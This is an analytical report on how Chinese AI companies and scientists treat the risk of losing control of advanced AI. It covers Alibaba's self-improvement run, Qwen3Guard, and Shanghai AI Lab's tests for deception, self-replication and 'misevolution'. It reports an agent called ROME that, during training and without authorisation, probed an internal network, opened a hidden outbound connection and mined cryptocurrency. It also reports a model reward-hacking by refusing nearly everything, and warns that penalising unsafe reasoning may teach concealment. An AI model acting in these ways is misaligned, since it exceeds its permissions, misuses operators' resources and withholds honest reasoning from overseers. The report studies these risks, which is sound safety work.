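Small companies under commercial pressure may have no staff to spare for a distant danger. MiniMax had 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025 and spent $253 million on research that year, against revenue of $79 million. Its share price later fell from HK$1,330 to HK$156, according to *MiniMax创始人罕见访谈* (汤, 2026). Its safety staff must also deal with Talkie and its Chinese version, which together had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. The risk that a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm is more immediate than the risk that an AGI refuses to shut down.

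Lack of money alone is a poor explanation, however. MiniMax ended 2025 with about $1.05 billion in cash and financial investments, and raised another HK$4.8 billion in January. Ten alignment researchers would have been about 2% of its staff. It would also cost MiniMax very little to state which test results would make it withhold a model's weights.

Alternatively, the leaders may not believe in the risk, or may think it too remote to plan for. Yan's remarks fit this explanation better. A founder who feared losing control of AGI but couldn't afford a safety team would probably still mention the danger when describing models that help build their successors, and would hesitate to promise open weights all the way to AGI. MiniMax's signature in Seoul is evidence against this explanation, because the company accepted there that it might have to stop developing a model. But it hasn't carried out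 the publicly checkable part of that promise. On balance, MiniMax's leaders probably regard loss of control as a low priority. StepFun's record is too thin to support a similar judgement about Jiang, and Zhu's signature suggests that Zhu takes the risk more seriously.

MiniMax's growth should help show which of the two explanations is right. Yan said that by August 2026 its sales were running at more than $800 million a year, about ten times its 2025 revenue. If the company lacked only money and people, it should now start hiring for alignment and publishing tests of whether its models resist shutdown or cheat in training. If it grows several times larger and its next annual report still treats safety as a matter of content and data protection, lack of staff will no longer be a convincing explanation.

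StepFun may not publish figures of that kind, but its response to offers of help would help show whether it is worried about loss of control. Outside groups such as Concordia AI can already test a Chinese lab's models for this risk, so a company can start testing without its own team. A lab that was worried but short of staff would have good reason to let these groups test its models before a release and to publish what they found.

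## Alibaba: its superintelligence roadmap set against its safety work

Alibaba can't blame a shortage of money or staff for gaps in its safety work, as MiniMax and StepFun perhaps could. In the second quarter of 2026, its AI cloud and computing services brought in about 48 billion yuan and its capital spending was about 68 billion, according to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). Its stated goal of superintelligence is also the most ambitious of the six companies' goals.

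Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has explained in some detail how AI will improve itself, but his main speech on the subject didn't discuss how people would stay in control of it. The clearest warnings from inside the company came from a Qwen leader who has since left and from researchers whose agent broke the rules of its training environment.

### Wu's three stages

Wu presented his roadmap on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* includes a full translation. Wu defined AGI as a system with general cognitive abilities like a person's, and said that achieving it "now appears inevitable". He expected AGI to free people from 80% of routine work, but saw it as a step towards superintelligence, which he thought could solve problems in medicine, energy and interstellar travel.

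| Stage | Relation to people | What AI does | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of intelligence | Learns from them | Absorbs the internet's text and learns to converse and reason | The past few years |
| Autonomous action | Assists them | Breaks down goals that people set, and uses and makes tools | Now |
| Self-iteration | Surpasses them | Learns from raw data and improves its own training | No date given |

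Wu thinks the third stage needs two things. The first is direct access to data about the physical world. He said a car company's chief executive plans next year's model using second-hand information from customer surveys and internal discussions, and that an AI with all the underlying data about the vehicle could design a much better one.

The second is self-learning. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data and upgrade their own architecture. They would also keep learning while in use, with each interaction slightly adjusting the model. Wu expected an early form of superintelligence to emerge from many such cycles. After that "singularity", he said, technological progress would accelerate beyond what people can imagine. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng also wants models to speed up AI research, but he doesn't expect a singularity.

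Wu said that people define the goals in the second stage. He didn't say who would define them in the third, when models would optimise themselves and correct their own biases. A model needs some standard to tell a bias from a correct answer, and people would need a way to change that standard if they found it was wrong.

To prepare for this, Wu said Alibaba was spending 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on AI infrastructure over three years, and would spend more later. He expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

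### What Wu said about danger

Near the end of the speech, Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence greater than their own. He answered, "We are optimistic about the future", then described how people would work. He said programmers could already give an instruction and have AI build a system overnight, and that one day everyone might have the equivalent of 100 GPUs working for them. He didn't mention accidents, misuse, alignment, shutdown or loss of control.

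Wu compared superintelligence to electricity, which multiplied people's physical power. The comparison suits a tool that acts only on instructions, but it is less convincing for the system in his third stage, because electricity doesn't redesign itself or act on goals.

The omission is hard to explain by ignorance. Alibaba had contributed to the TC260 framework published that month, which warned about sudden leaps in intelligence, so someone at the company probably knew that officials saw danger in the kind of leap Wu welcomed. Wu may not have read the framework, and a speech to developers and customers is an unlikely place for warnings. But he also talked about interstellar travel, so he wasn't confining himself to products.

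Wu returned to the theme at the same conference on 22 September 2026. He estimated that machines do less than 3% as much thinking as people, and predicted that they would eventually do 1,000 times as much as people. Machines would then do 99.9% of all thinking, and he said they already do about that share of physical work. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) reports that he again ended optimistically, saying "The more powerful AI becomes, the more powerful humans become".

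If Wu's numbers are right, people could check only a tiny fraction of what machines think. They might still keep control, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and some AI systems could check others. But someone would have to build those checks and make sure the checking systems were trustworthy. Yicai Global's account of the speech covers chips, data centres and the value of giving people more free time, but not this problem.

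Wu did mention human values in 2026, when explaining why Alibaba also trains models for speech, images and video. According to 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, he said that a clever enough brain was not sufficient, and that AI also had to understand sounds, images and expressions and align with human culture, taste and values. An AI that understands people's values would be more pleasant to talk to and probably a better product, but it might still not act on those values when its task gave it a reason not to.

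### Self-improvement becomes a project

By September 2026 Alibaba was already trying out the third stage. Wu named recursive self-improvement as the specific route to superintelligence, according to 李, and the company announced that its Qwen3.8-Max model had spent more than a month improving its own training. 山竹 (2026), in *吴泳铭的机器智能预言和阿里的云栖时刻*, describes the cycle:

1. The model reads logs from internal tests and feedback from users to find out what it does badly.
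2. It builds a process for generating training data that might correct the weakness.
3. It designs experiments, diagnoses errors and tries the data on a small model.
4. Data that helps the small model goes into the training of the Max model.

Alibaba counted 33 successful rounds of self-improvement. The updated model's score on independent tester Artificial Analysis's intelligence index rose from 40 to 45, according to Alibaba's announcement, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026). Other training techniques also contributed, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from self-improvement.

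The model also adapted the software that runs another Qwen model to a chip that was new to it, nearly doubling the amount of work the chip could do. In another experiment, it spent more than 60 hours designing part of a chip and reduced its area by 42% without losing performance.

李 writes that people took no part in the month-long run. 字母榜's *Qwen新1号位首次亮相，刘大一恒能否顶住压力？* (2026) says they took almost no part, but also reports that Liu Dayiheng, the head of Qwen's language models, said self-improvement had only begun to enter training and chip design. People had evidently set up the project and decided what to do with the results, so this was a partial form of recursive self-improvement, though more advanced than DeepSeek's use of agents to build practice environments.

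None of these accounts mentions a safety test in the cycle. They describe checking whether new data improves a small model's performance, which would catch useless data but not necessarily data that taught the model to deceive its testers. Alibaba may have run safety tests without announcing them, since launch announcements leave out a lot. But it had good reason to mention any it had run, because eight days earlier TC260 had warned in the third version of its framework that recursive self-improvement could outrun human foresight and control.

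### Belief and the cloud business

Wu's predictions also help sell Alibaba's services. In 2025 he predicted that large models would become the next operating system and that a "super AI cloud" would be the next computer, with only five or six such clouds in the world. Alibaba intended to own one of them. A year later, he described thinking as a commodity that someone would have to supply on a vast scale, using models, chips and cloud computing, all of which Alibaba was investing in.

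In its introduction to the essay by Afra, ChinaTalk found Wu sincere, but thought the jump in Alibaba's share price was probably a bigger reason the company had started talking about superintelligence. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, talks about AI more as an investor. *‘We’re all in’* (Ye, 2026) reports that he told a Paris conference in June 2026 that Alibaba was investing across the whole AI industry instead of betting on one part of it.

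There is also evidence that Wu means what he says. Afra describes him as a reserved, technically minded co-founder who rarely speaks in public, so he isn't a habitual promoter. In June 2026 Alibaba merged its main model division with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, and put Wu directly in charge (凤凰网科技, *阿里巴巴成立Token Foundry事业部，由CEO吴泳铭负责*, 2026). *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (Chen, 2026) connects the change with Alibaba's search for new sources of growth, so it too fits both explanations. The self-improvement project is stronger evidence, because Alibaba has put its best model to work on the third stage of Wu's roadmap.

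Wu most likely believes in the roadmap and also knows that it helps sell cloud computing. If the roadmap were only marketing, his lack of concern would be weak evidence about whether expecting AGI leads people to fear it, because he wouldn't expect it himself. If he is sincere, he is a clear example of someone who expects AI to surpass people and rewrite itself but expresses no fear of it in public. A sales motive doesn't fully explain his silence, since Anthropic also sells access to its models and often talks about the dangers of AI.

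### Lin Junyang's worry, and his successor

Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, spoke more candidly about danger at the AGI-Next summit in January 2026. He wanted AI to respond to its surroundings without waiting for a person's prompt, but said this made him very worried about safety. He was more afraid of a model doing something it shouldn't than saying it, and gave the example of a model deciding by itself to throw a bomb into the conference hall. He compared the remedy to raising a child, who needs to be pointed in the right direction.

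Lin also thought that AI would soon be able to train AI, because it could replace much of what his own team did every day. He expected models to become more independent too, and saw that their independence brought a danger that filtering a chatbot's answers wouldn't remove. He raised this danger only briefly, in a panel discussion, and didn't propose a method for addressing it. But he spoke six months before Xi Jinping's speech on keeping AI under human control, so he wasn't following an official cue.

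Lin left Alibaba in March 2026, and no known evidence connects his departure with safety. 字母榜 reports that Zhou Jingren, a senior Alibaba technologist, filled in before Wu took charge of Token Foundry. Liu, who joined Alibaba in 2021 and had been running Qwen's training, then became head of the language models. Osawa's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team* attributes the news of Liu's appointment to two employees and says the appointment clarified the team's leadership after several reorganisations.

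In September 2026 Liu made his first public appearance in the job, right after Wu's speech. He talked about self-improvement, the next generation of models, and plans to scale them to between five and ten trillion parameters. Neither 山竹 nor 李 mentions him voicing any worry like Lin's. Liu was presenting a product roadmap, whereas Lin was talking with other researchers, so the occasion may explain the change of tone as much as the person does. But Qwen no longer has a leader known for raising the problem.

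### How Qwen3Guard screens a conversation

Alibaba's most detailed public safety work addresses what models say, the danger that worried Lin less. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen team, describes a family of filters that anyone can download, each a language model trained to read and label conversations. They work in 119 languages and dialects, and the smallest needs little computing power to run alongside a chatbot.

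Qwen3Guard checks for nine kinds of content: violence, non-violent crime, sexual material, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts such as discrimination, politically sensitive topics, copyright violations and attempts to jailbreak a model. It labels each request or reply safe, controversial or unsafe. The controversial label is for cases on which reasonable customers might disagree. A children's education company could block this material, while a research service could let it through.

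The team had few examples of controversial text, so it used disagreement between models to find more. It split its training data in half and trained a strict model and a lenient one on the first half. Both models then labelled the second half, and the team marked the examples where the models disagreed as controversial. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

One version of Qwen3Guard checks a whole reply after the chatbot has finished. Another checks each token as the chatbot writes it, so that the service can cut off a dangerous answer before the user sees all of it. This streaming version has two small classifiers attached to the last layer of a Qwen model, one for the user's request and one for each new token of the reply. To avoid stopping a conversation because of one misleading word, the filter reacts only when it flags two tokens in a row.

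To train the second classifier, the team needed to know where each unsafe reply became unsafe, and people often disagree about the exact word. The team therefore automated the labelling:

1. It cut an unsafe reply short after a given token and had several models complete it in different ways.
2. The other version of Qwen3Guard judged the completed replies. If at least 85% were unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate.
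3. A larger Qwen model read only the text up to that token and judged whether it was already unsafe. This step was necessary because models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way.
4. The first token to pass both tests marked the beginning of the unsafe part.

The researchers measured the filters with the F1 score, which falls when a filter misses harmful text and also when it flags harmless text.

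| Test (scores out of 100) | Best earlier filter | Largest Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| English requests, average | 87.0 | 90.0 |
| English replies, average | 79.9 | 83.9 |
| Chinese requests, average | 68.4 | 85.1 |
| Chinese replies, average | 63.0 | 87.1 |
| Politically sensitive requests in Chinese | 48.3 | 88.6 |
| Politically sensitive replies in Chinese | 46.5 | 90.4 |

These scores are for the version that reads finished text. The averages are slightly inflated, because the team counted the better of the filter's strict and lenient scores on each test. The team also wrote the political test, which the foreign filters weren't designed for. Even so, the largest improvement was in political content, which Chinese regulators care about most and which has little to do with losing control of AI.

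The streaming version scored about two points lower on average, a small loss in exchange for catching harm early. In 86% of replies without reasoning, it first flagged harm in the same sentence that human reviewers had marked as the start. It was slower with replies that included the model's reasoning, which tends to be long and messy, but caught about two-thirds of these within 128 tokens.

### From filter to training

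The Qwen team also used the Qwen3Guard filter to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to behave more safely. In the first attempt, the model earned a point only when the filter classified both its reasoning and its answer as safe. The model learned to refuse nearly everything, and its refusal rate when it answered without reasoning first rose from 13% to 97%. This is a simple form of reward hacking, because the model could earn the point by refusing requests instead of answering them safely.

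The team then added a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. According to an independent filter, the share of safe answers rose from 65% to 98%, while refusals fell to 5%. A second, stricter judge rated only 87% of the answers safe, up from 48%. The work is modest in scale but useful for alignment, because the team changed how the model behaves instead of only blocking its output.

But both versions of the reward also punished unsafe reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. Zhipu acknowledged this danger in its survey answers. The Qwen team had an understandable motive, since a model's reasoning can contain usable instructions for making a bomb, but the method is less suited to dealing with a model that has plans of its own.

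Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's content filter, classifies whether text is harmful, so it can easily miss an agent trying to avoid shutdown. Such an agent may only need to copy a file or change a permission, using a command that engineers type every day. The filter's nine categories don't include deceiving an overseer, gaining unauthorised access or resisting shutdown. Alibaba could train a similar filter to detect these behaviours in a model's reasoning, which might well help, provided the model wrote its plans down.

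### Guardrails for agents

Alibaba Cloud's products for businesses that run agents are more relevant to control because they limit what an agent can do. In July 2026 the company presented sandboxes and security tools for agents at a forum in Shanghai (赵, *阿里云WAIC论坛*). In September it launched AgentCore, a platform on which businesses can build, run and monitor agents. According to LiveNews.co.nz, security is built into the layer on which the agents operate.

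Li Feifei, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, said businesses need security, control, trust and identity, among other things, before they can use agents widely. 山竹 explains that in practice businesses have to manage each agent's permissions, verify its identity, keep records for security audits and keep different sets of data separate. Denying an agent access to the customer database prevents it from deleting the data, whether it has misunderstood its instructions or has some purpose of its own.

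These limits serve a commercial purpose, since companies won't trust important work to agents that might leak data or wreck a system. They also get weaker as agents become more useful, because an agent that manages a company's whole software system needs access to most of it. Someone then has to notice if it misuses that access. Alibaba Cloud has disclosed some tests for misalignment, though it finished just behind Zhipu in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index.

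### The agent called ROME

Around the end of 2025, researchers affiliated with Alibaba had seen what can happen when such limits fail. *Let It Flow* (2025) presents ROME, an open-source agent based on a Qwen model and built mainly for programming. The researchers trained it on more than a million records of agents at work and by reinforcement learning in sandboxes. Most of the paper is about making this training fast and effective, but a short section on safety describes an unplanned incident.

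Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. They included attempts to probe the company's internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured system or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs.

The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with the agent using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it. In one case, the agent had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, which could have let someone bypass the company's defences. It had also diverted some processors from training to mining cryptocurrency.

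The agent hadn't been told to do any of this and didn't need to do it to complete its tasks. The researchers called the actions "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools while training it with reinforcement learning. In writing about AI risk, "instrumental" usually describes something that helps a system achieve almost any goal, such as acquiring money or computing power. Mining would fit that description if ROME had meant to use the proceeds, but the paper doesn't show that it planned to. The agent may instead have been trying out actions it had learned from its training data, which included a lot of public code. That would be less sinister, but the agent would still have used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency without permission.

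The account also leaves out how often this happened and who received the currency, so outsiders can't judge how serious it was. It does show that the agent exceeded the limits the researchers intended, even though they describe their sandbox system as secure and say it restricts each sandbox's network access. DeepSeek's agents also tried to get round barriers during training, but the clearest damage DeepSeek reported was to its own machines, whereas ROME reached the outside world.

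The researchers concluded that current models are "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". They sorted the problems into three groups. The first is harmful action, whether the agent starts it or an attacker tricks the agent into it. The second is failure to stay within limits that people set, including drifting from the original goal and doing something irreversible without permission. The third is untrustworthiness, such as hiding a side objective or tampering with logs. The second and third groups cover much of what people mean by loss of control, which Qwen3Guard's categories barely address.

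The researchers then created training examples to correct the behaviour. An automated system planted traps in ordinary tasks, such as a chance to finish a programming job faster by changing a protected system file. The researchers paired these tasks with examples of an agent completing them safely and used the examples in later training, hoping the agent would learn to recognise such traps by itself. They also promised to study the problem more systematically and asked other researchers to pay attention to it.

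This disclosure is the best evidence that people at Alibaba take loss of control seriously. The team could have fixed the firewall settings and published its paper without mentioning the incident, and mentioning it didn't help the reputation of Alibaba's cloud security. The disclosure is much weaker evidence about Wu, whose company announced the month-long self-improvement run nine months later. The firewall detected ROME because the agent sent traffic where it shouldn't have, but no firewall would have detected a subtle fault if Qwen3.8-Max had put one into its own training data.

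## Chinese institutions that do warn of loss of control

Eddie Wu did not mention the danger of losing control of superintelligence, although others in China already had. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, had told a Shanghai conference the year before that AI would eliminate humans if they did nothing about it. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, tests other developers' models for signs that they might deceive people or copy themselves. Most of the people who warn about loss of control hold academic or public posts and don't depend on selling models. ByteDance is an exception, having set up an alignment department in October 2026.

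### Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines

Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, spent over a decade at IBM in the United States and later ran AI at the online retailer JD.com. He has said he has been thinking about AGI since 2016. His public interest in safety is more recent, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers.

Zhou's best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law". He wants safety and capability to advance at the same pace, along a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Nobody has a common scale for them, so this is a statement of priorities rather than an enforceable rule. It is still a criticism of the industry, because Zhou often says that safety work lags behind.

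*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper that set out the idea, also proposed a "yellow line", a level of capability at which developers should start much stricter testing, before a model nears the "red line" of extreme danger. It presented the yellow line as an addition to existing safety frameworks such as Anthropic's.

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI built these lines into their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which covers misuse, accidents, wider social risks and loss of control. AI45Lab's website for the framework distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop overseeing it. If machines come to do 99.9% of all thinking, as Wu forecasts, the result could be passive loss of control.

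For each danger, the framework calls for examining where people will use the model, where the threat comes from, and which abilities would make the harm possible. The threat comes from an attacker in cases of misuse, and from the model's own tendency to undermine control in cases of loss of control. A model that can copy itself is therefore more worrying if it also resists shutdown and has access to outside servers.

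A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line marks a realistic scenario that could lead to it. The lines divide models into three zones:

- Green: the developer can release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who uses the model and how.
- Red: the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

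Unlike the tiers in DeepSeek's December policy, these zones don't depend on how capable rivals' models are, and the red zone can stop development as well as release. But the laboratory can't make companies apply the framework.

### What the laboratory's tests found

Shanghai AI Lab published its first test results the same month, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). None of the 18 models it tested crossed a red line. Eight were from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the rest were from American companies and Mistral.

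| Risk area | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research | None crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Researchers couldn't rule out yellow for most |
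| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given |

The result for uncontrolled AI research is less reassuring than it looks. The report describes the test as checking whether a model only appears to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing a different one. That is important to check, but it provides little evidence about whether a model could carry out AI research without people. The report also found that safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion were gradually declining in newer models.

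These tests were much closer to Western ones than earlier Chinese work had been. Elmgren and colleagues report that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed the similarity in the risks tested and the methods. The laboratory used Inspect, the British government's free testing tool. Elmgren and colleagues still consider Chinese safety work far less mature than American work.

In February 2026 the laboratory published an update in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The 13 models it tested included some from Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba, so the two rounds together covered every one of the six AGI labs except StepFun. Developers have since replaced most of these models with stronger ones, but two of the findings also apply to newer systems.

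The first concerns training data. Models trained on data with only 1% to 5% bad examples became dishonest about unrelated subjects too. A lab that lets a model generate its own training data, as Alibaba did for a month, would therefore need to catch bad examples even when they make up a small share of the data.

The second concerns agents that build up memories and make their own tools. They can pick up unsafe shortcuts as they work, which Liu and colleagues call "misevolution". Reminding the agents to act safely gave only superficial protection. The finding supports the worry that tests before release are a poor guide to how a model will behave if it keeps learning.

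The laboratory can publish unwelcome results more easily than a company can, because none of the models in either round was its own and a bad score couldn't hurt its sales or reputation. It has been less convincing at fixing the problems it finds. It presents its own model, SafeWork-R1, as an example of building safety in from the start, but *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds no obvious fundamental difference between how it was trained and how such models are usually trained.

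Zhipu, an AGI lab, has now joined this kind of work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published in November, has eight contributors, three from Zhipu and five from Concordia AI. Contributing to the framework doesn't bind Zhipu to follow it, but it does mean some of the company's staff have spent time on risks that its prospectus left out.

### Four scientists and their warnings

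Several of China's best-connected scientists had been talking about AI doom for years by September 2026, when Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that nobody in China talks about it (凤凰网). The table draws on *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) and on Concordia AI's summary of Zhang Ya-Qin's December 2025 lecture.

| Scientist | Ties to industry or the state | Position |
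|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Leads Tsinghua's College of AI; his undergraduate programme feeds leading start-ups; Xi has publicly praised his work | If people do nothing, AI will eliminate them |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu | Deception by models is a growing problem, and agents will cause unpredictable chains of failures |
| Zeng Yi | Professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; sits on a national AI governance committee | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
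| Xue Lan | Tsinghua dean and adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | People could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI |

Yao gave the bluntest warning. He said AI researchers had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than people, and that there was "absolutely no question" about the outcome if nobody acted. He thought the destruction could come from loss of control over the machines or from malicious people misusing them.

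Zeng has acted on his concern. He directs a Beijing institute for AI safety and is one of the lead researchers on a set of tests for severe AI risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents the tests. Some of the team also belong to the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment.

Xue may have had the most influence on policy. In 2021 he chaired a science ministry advisory body that published ethical norms for AI, including a call to keep AI always under human control. Xi used almost the same words in Shanghai five years later. Singer and colleagues suspected in 2025 that Xue and his allies were influencing the leadership's thinking, though Xi may have got the phrase elsewhere.

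*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues against the idea that these warnings are meant to reassure foreigners, because most of the statements it examines were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. It acknowledges that some scientists may speak about safety to look farsighted.

Institutions whose leaders warn of the danger also don't always do much work on it. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and has said that people should invest as much in dealing with risks as in their passion for development, but BAAI has produced little safety research. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while it was still rudimentary. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason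 to stress the problem.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Three of the four scientists, all but Zhang Ya-Qin, have helped to build or lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. Its backers call it China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China in talks abroad. It also advises the government but, unlike the British institute, doesn't test models itself.

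The association is better described as a "network", the literal translation of its Chinese name. It links universities, state-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry. Tsinghua provides its address and phone number. According to Elmgren and colleagues, it still had no staff or budget of its own in October 2025, though an official from China's economic planning agency had confirmed that the government supported it.

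The association's founding document is more direct about the danger than the Chinese companies' pledge. It calls for early warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Many of the people involved seem to believe the danger is real. The government may have backed them mainly to get a seat in international talks, which is how Singer and colleagues interpret its motives.

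Singer and colleagues do not describe any of the six AGI labs as a member of the association. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba are indirectly connected to it because they signed the industry pledge whose revised version was released at one of its sessions. Zhipu also has close ties to Tsinghua, which owns part of the company. The association speaks for China about the dangers of AGI, but it can't require anything of the labs trying to build it.

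Zhou's influence has since become more practical. In March 2026 TC260, the standards committee, made him chair of its new working group on AI safety. Concordia AI reported that he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the group's first meeting. The group's early priorities include safety standards for agents. Such standards are often voluntary, but regulators can build them into rules companies must follow.

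### ByteDance's new department

ByteDance announced its safety department in an internal email in October 2026. The department, called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, belongs to Seed, the company's AI research unit. Yan Lin leads it and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, according to Caijing's *字节跳动 Seed 单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* (2026).

Its staff will write rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them, build safeguards and watch for new risks. Two of its aims are to keep agents within the permissions people have given them and to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ByteDance is therefore addressing both loss of control and misuse, although customers also want agents that stay within their permissions.

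The department's full size isn't public. It includes ByteDance's Responsible AI team and part of its Chat team, so some of the change is a reorganisation. ByteDance is also recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Ten is a lot by Chinese standards, if CMLKevin and Sun are right that the main companies each have only five to ten people on this work, but it is very few for ByteDance. More than 1,000 of its people helped to evaluate data for its Seedance video model alone, according to Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, which is about a separate "AI data and security" unit that mostly supplies training data.

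A more valuable promise is to give the new team computing power comparable to that of the teams building frontier models. OpenAI made a similar promise to its superalignment team, then disbanded the team within a year. Publishing research that needed a lot of computing would help show that ByteDance is keeping its promise. Seed also says it will seek independent testing.

The Chinese news site The Paper called Seed the first frontier lab in China with a separate department for safety and alignment. Zhipu already had a Safety Center, but the work it described to the Future of Life Institute concerned immediate product safety.

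ByteDance complicates the contrast between those who build AGI and those who worry about it. Seed's stated aim is to advance AGI, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), and it has models to sell. It acted three months after Xi's speech, when having a safety department had become politically attractive. It also told recruits that safety would decide whether models could be deployed at scale. But the six labs had the same political and commercial reasons, and none is known to have made the same offer of staff and computing power.

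### Eric Xu's case for speeding up

On 17 September 2026, five days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development, a journalist asked Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, what Huawei thought of the American labs' appeal. According to 凤凰网, Xu replied that American companies have more computing power, so perhaps only they know how complex their models are. He said Chinese developers need to speed up until they can "feel" the risks, and may then share the Americans' concern. He added that development and risk management should be balanced.

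Without dismissing the danger, Xu suggested that developers start to worry when their models become powerful enough to alarm them. That would explain why Chinese labs say less about loss of control than American ones, and implies that they will say more as they catch up. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Speed up their pace’* that an Oxford researcher agreed that Chinese labs can't yet see these risks.

The labs' own records only partly support him. An agent from an Alibaba-affiliated team had already mined cryptocurrency without permission, and DeepSeek's agents had damaged the system training them. So Chinese developers can experience small failures of control with the models they already have. Waiting to catch up before learning about larger failures is also risky, because the first unmistakable one could do serious harm.

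Huawei would profit from the faster pace. At the same event, Xu said the company can't yet meet Chinese demand for its AI chips, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Huawei also predicted that week that the world might have up to 900 billion active AI agents by 2035, about a hundred for every person. That expectation gives it a strong reason to find out how to control them before they arrive.

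### What the people who warn have in common

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue and Zhou all have academic or state-backed posts, and their main employers don't depend on selling a chatbot, so they can say that AI might kill everyone without worrying about a share price. Their high standing probably protects them too, since a professor whom Xi has praised can take public risks that a start-up founder might avoid. Some have close ties to industry, but Zhang Ya-Qin gave his lecture after leaving Baidu.

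They also know foreign researchers who share their concern. Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint warnings about AI. Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhou joined Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, at a safety forum that Concordia AI held in Shanghai in 2024. The AGI labs' founders lacked this sort of network. These contacts may have persuaded some of the scientists, or the scientists may have sought them out because they were already worried. Huang Tiejun was writing about machines that surpass the human brain in 2015, years before most of these meetings.

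Foreign contacts alone don't explain these warnings, since Moonshot's and StepFun's founders had also studied or worked with Americans. Freedom from commercial pressure probably matters more, though it may affect what people say more than what they believe. A founder who privately agreed with Yao would have good reasons to keep quiet.

The scientists don't all expect AGI soon. In his lecture, Zhang Ya-Qin put it 15 to 20 years away, and Huang Tiejun has consistently predicted it for around 2045. Zhang's definition requires breakthroughs in physical and biological intelligence as well as in software, so he could expect AI to match people at desk work much earlier. Even so, both think AGI's dangers deserve attention now.

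## How outside evaluators rate the labs

Zeng Yi, one of the Chinese scientists who have warned of extinction, was one of seven reviewers for the safety index that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026. The reviewers gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D-minus and DeepSeek an F, but they also failed an American company and a European one. Concordia AI, one of the evaluators that test models instead of grading companies, found in May 2026 that developers were getting better at preventing misuse but not at preventing loss of control.

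### Grades for nine companies

The index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers how prepared a company is for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, and the reviewers then graded the areas they knew about. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

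| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
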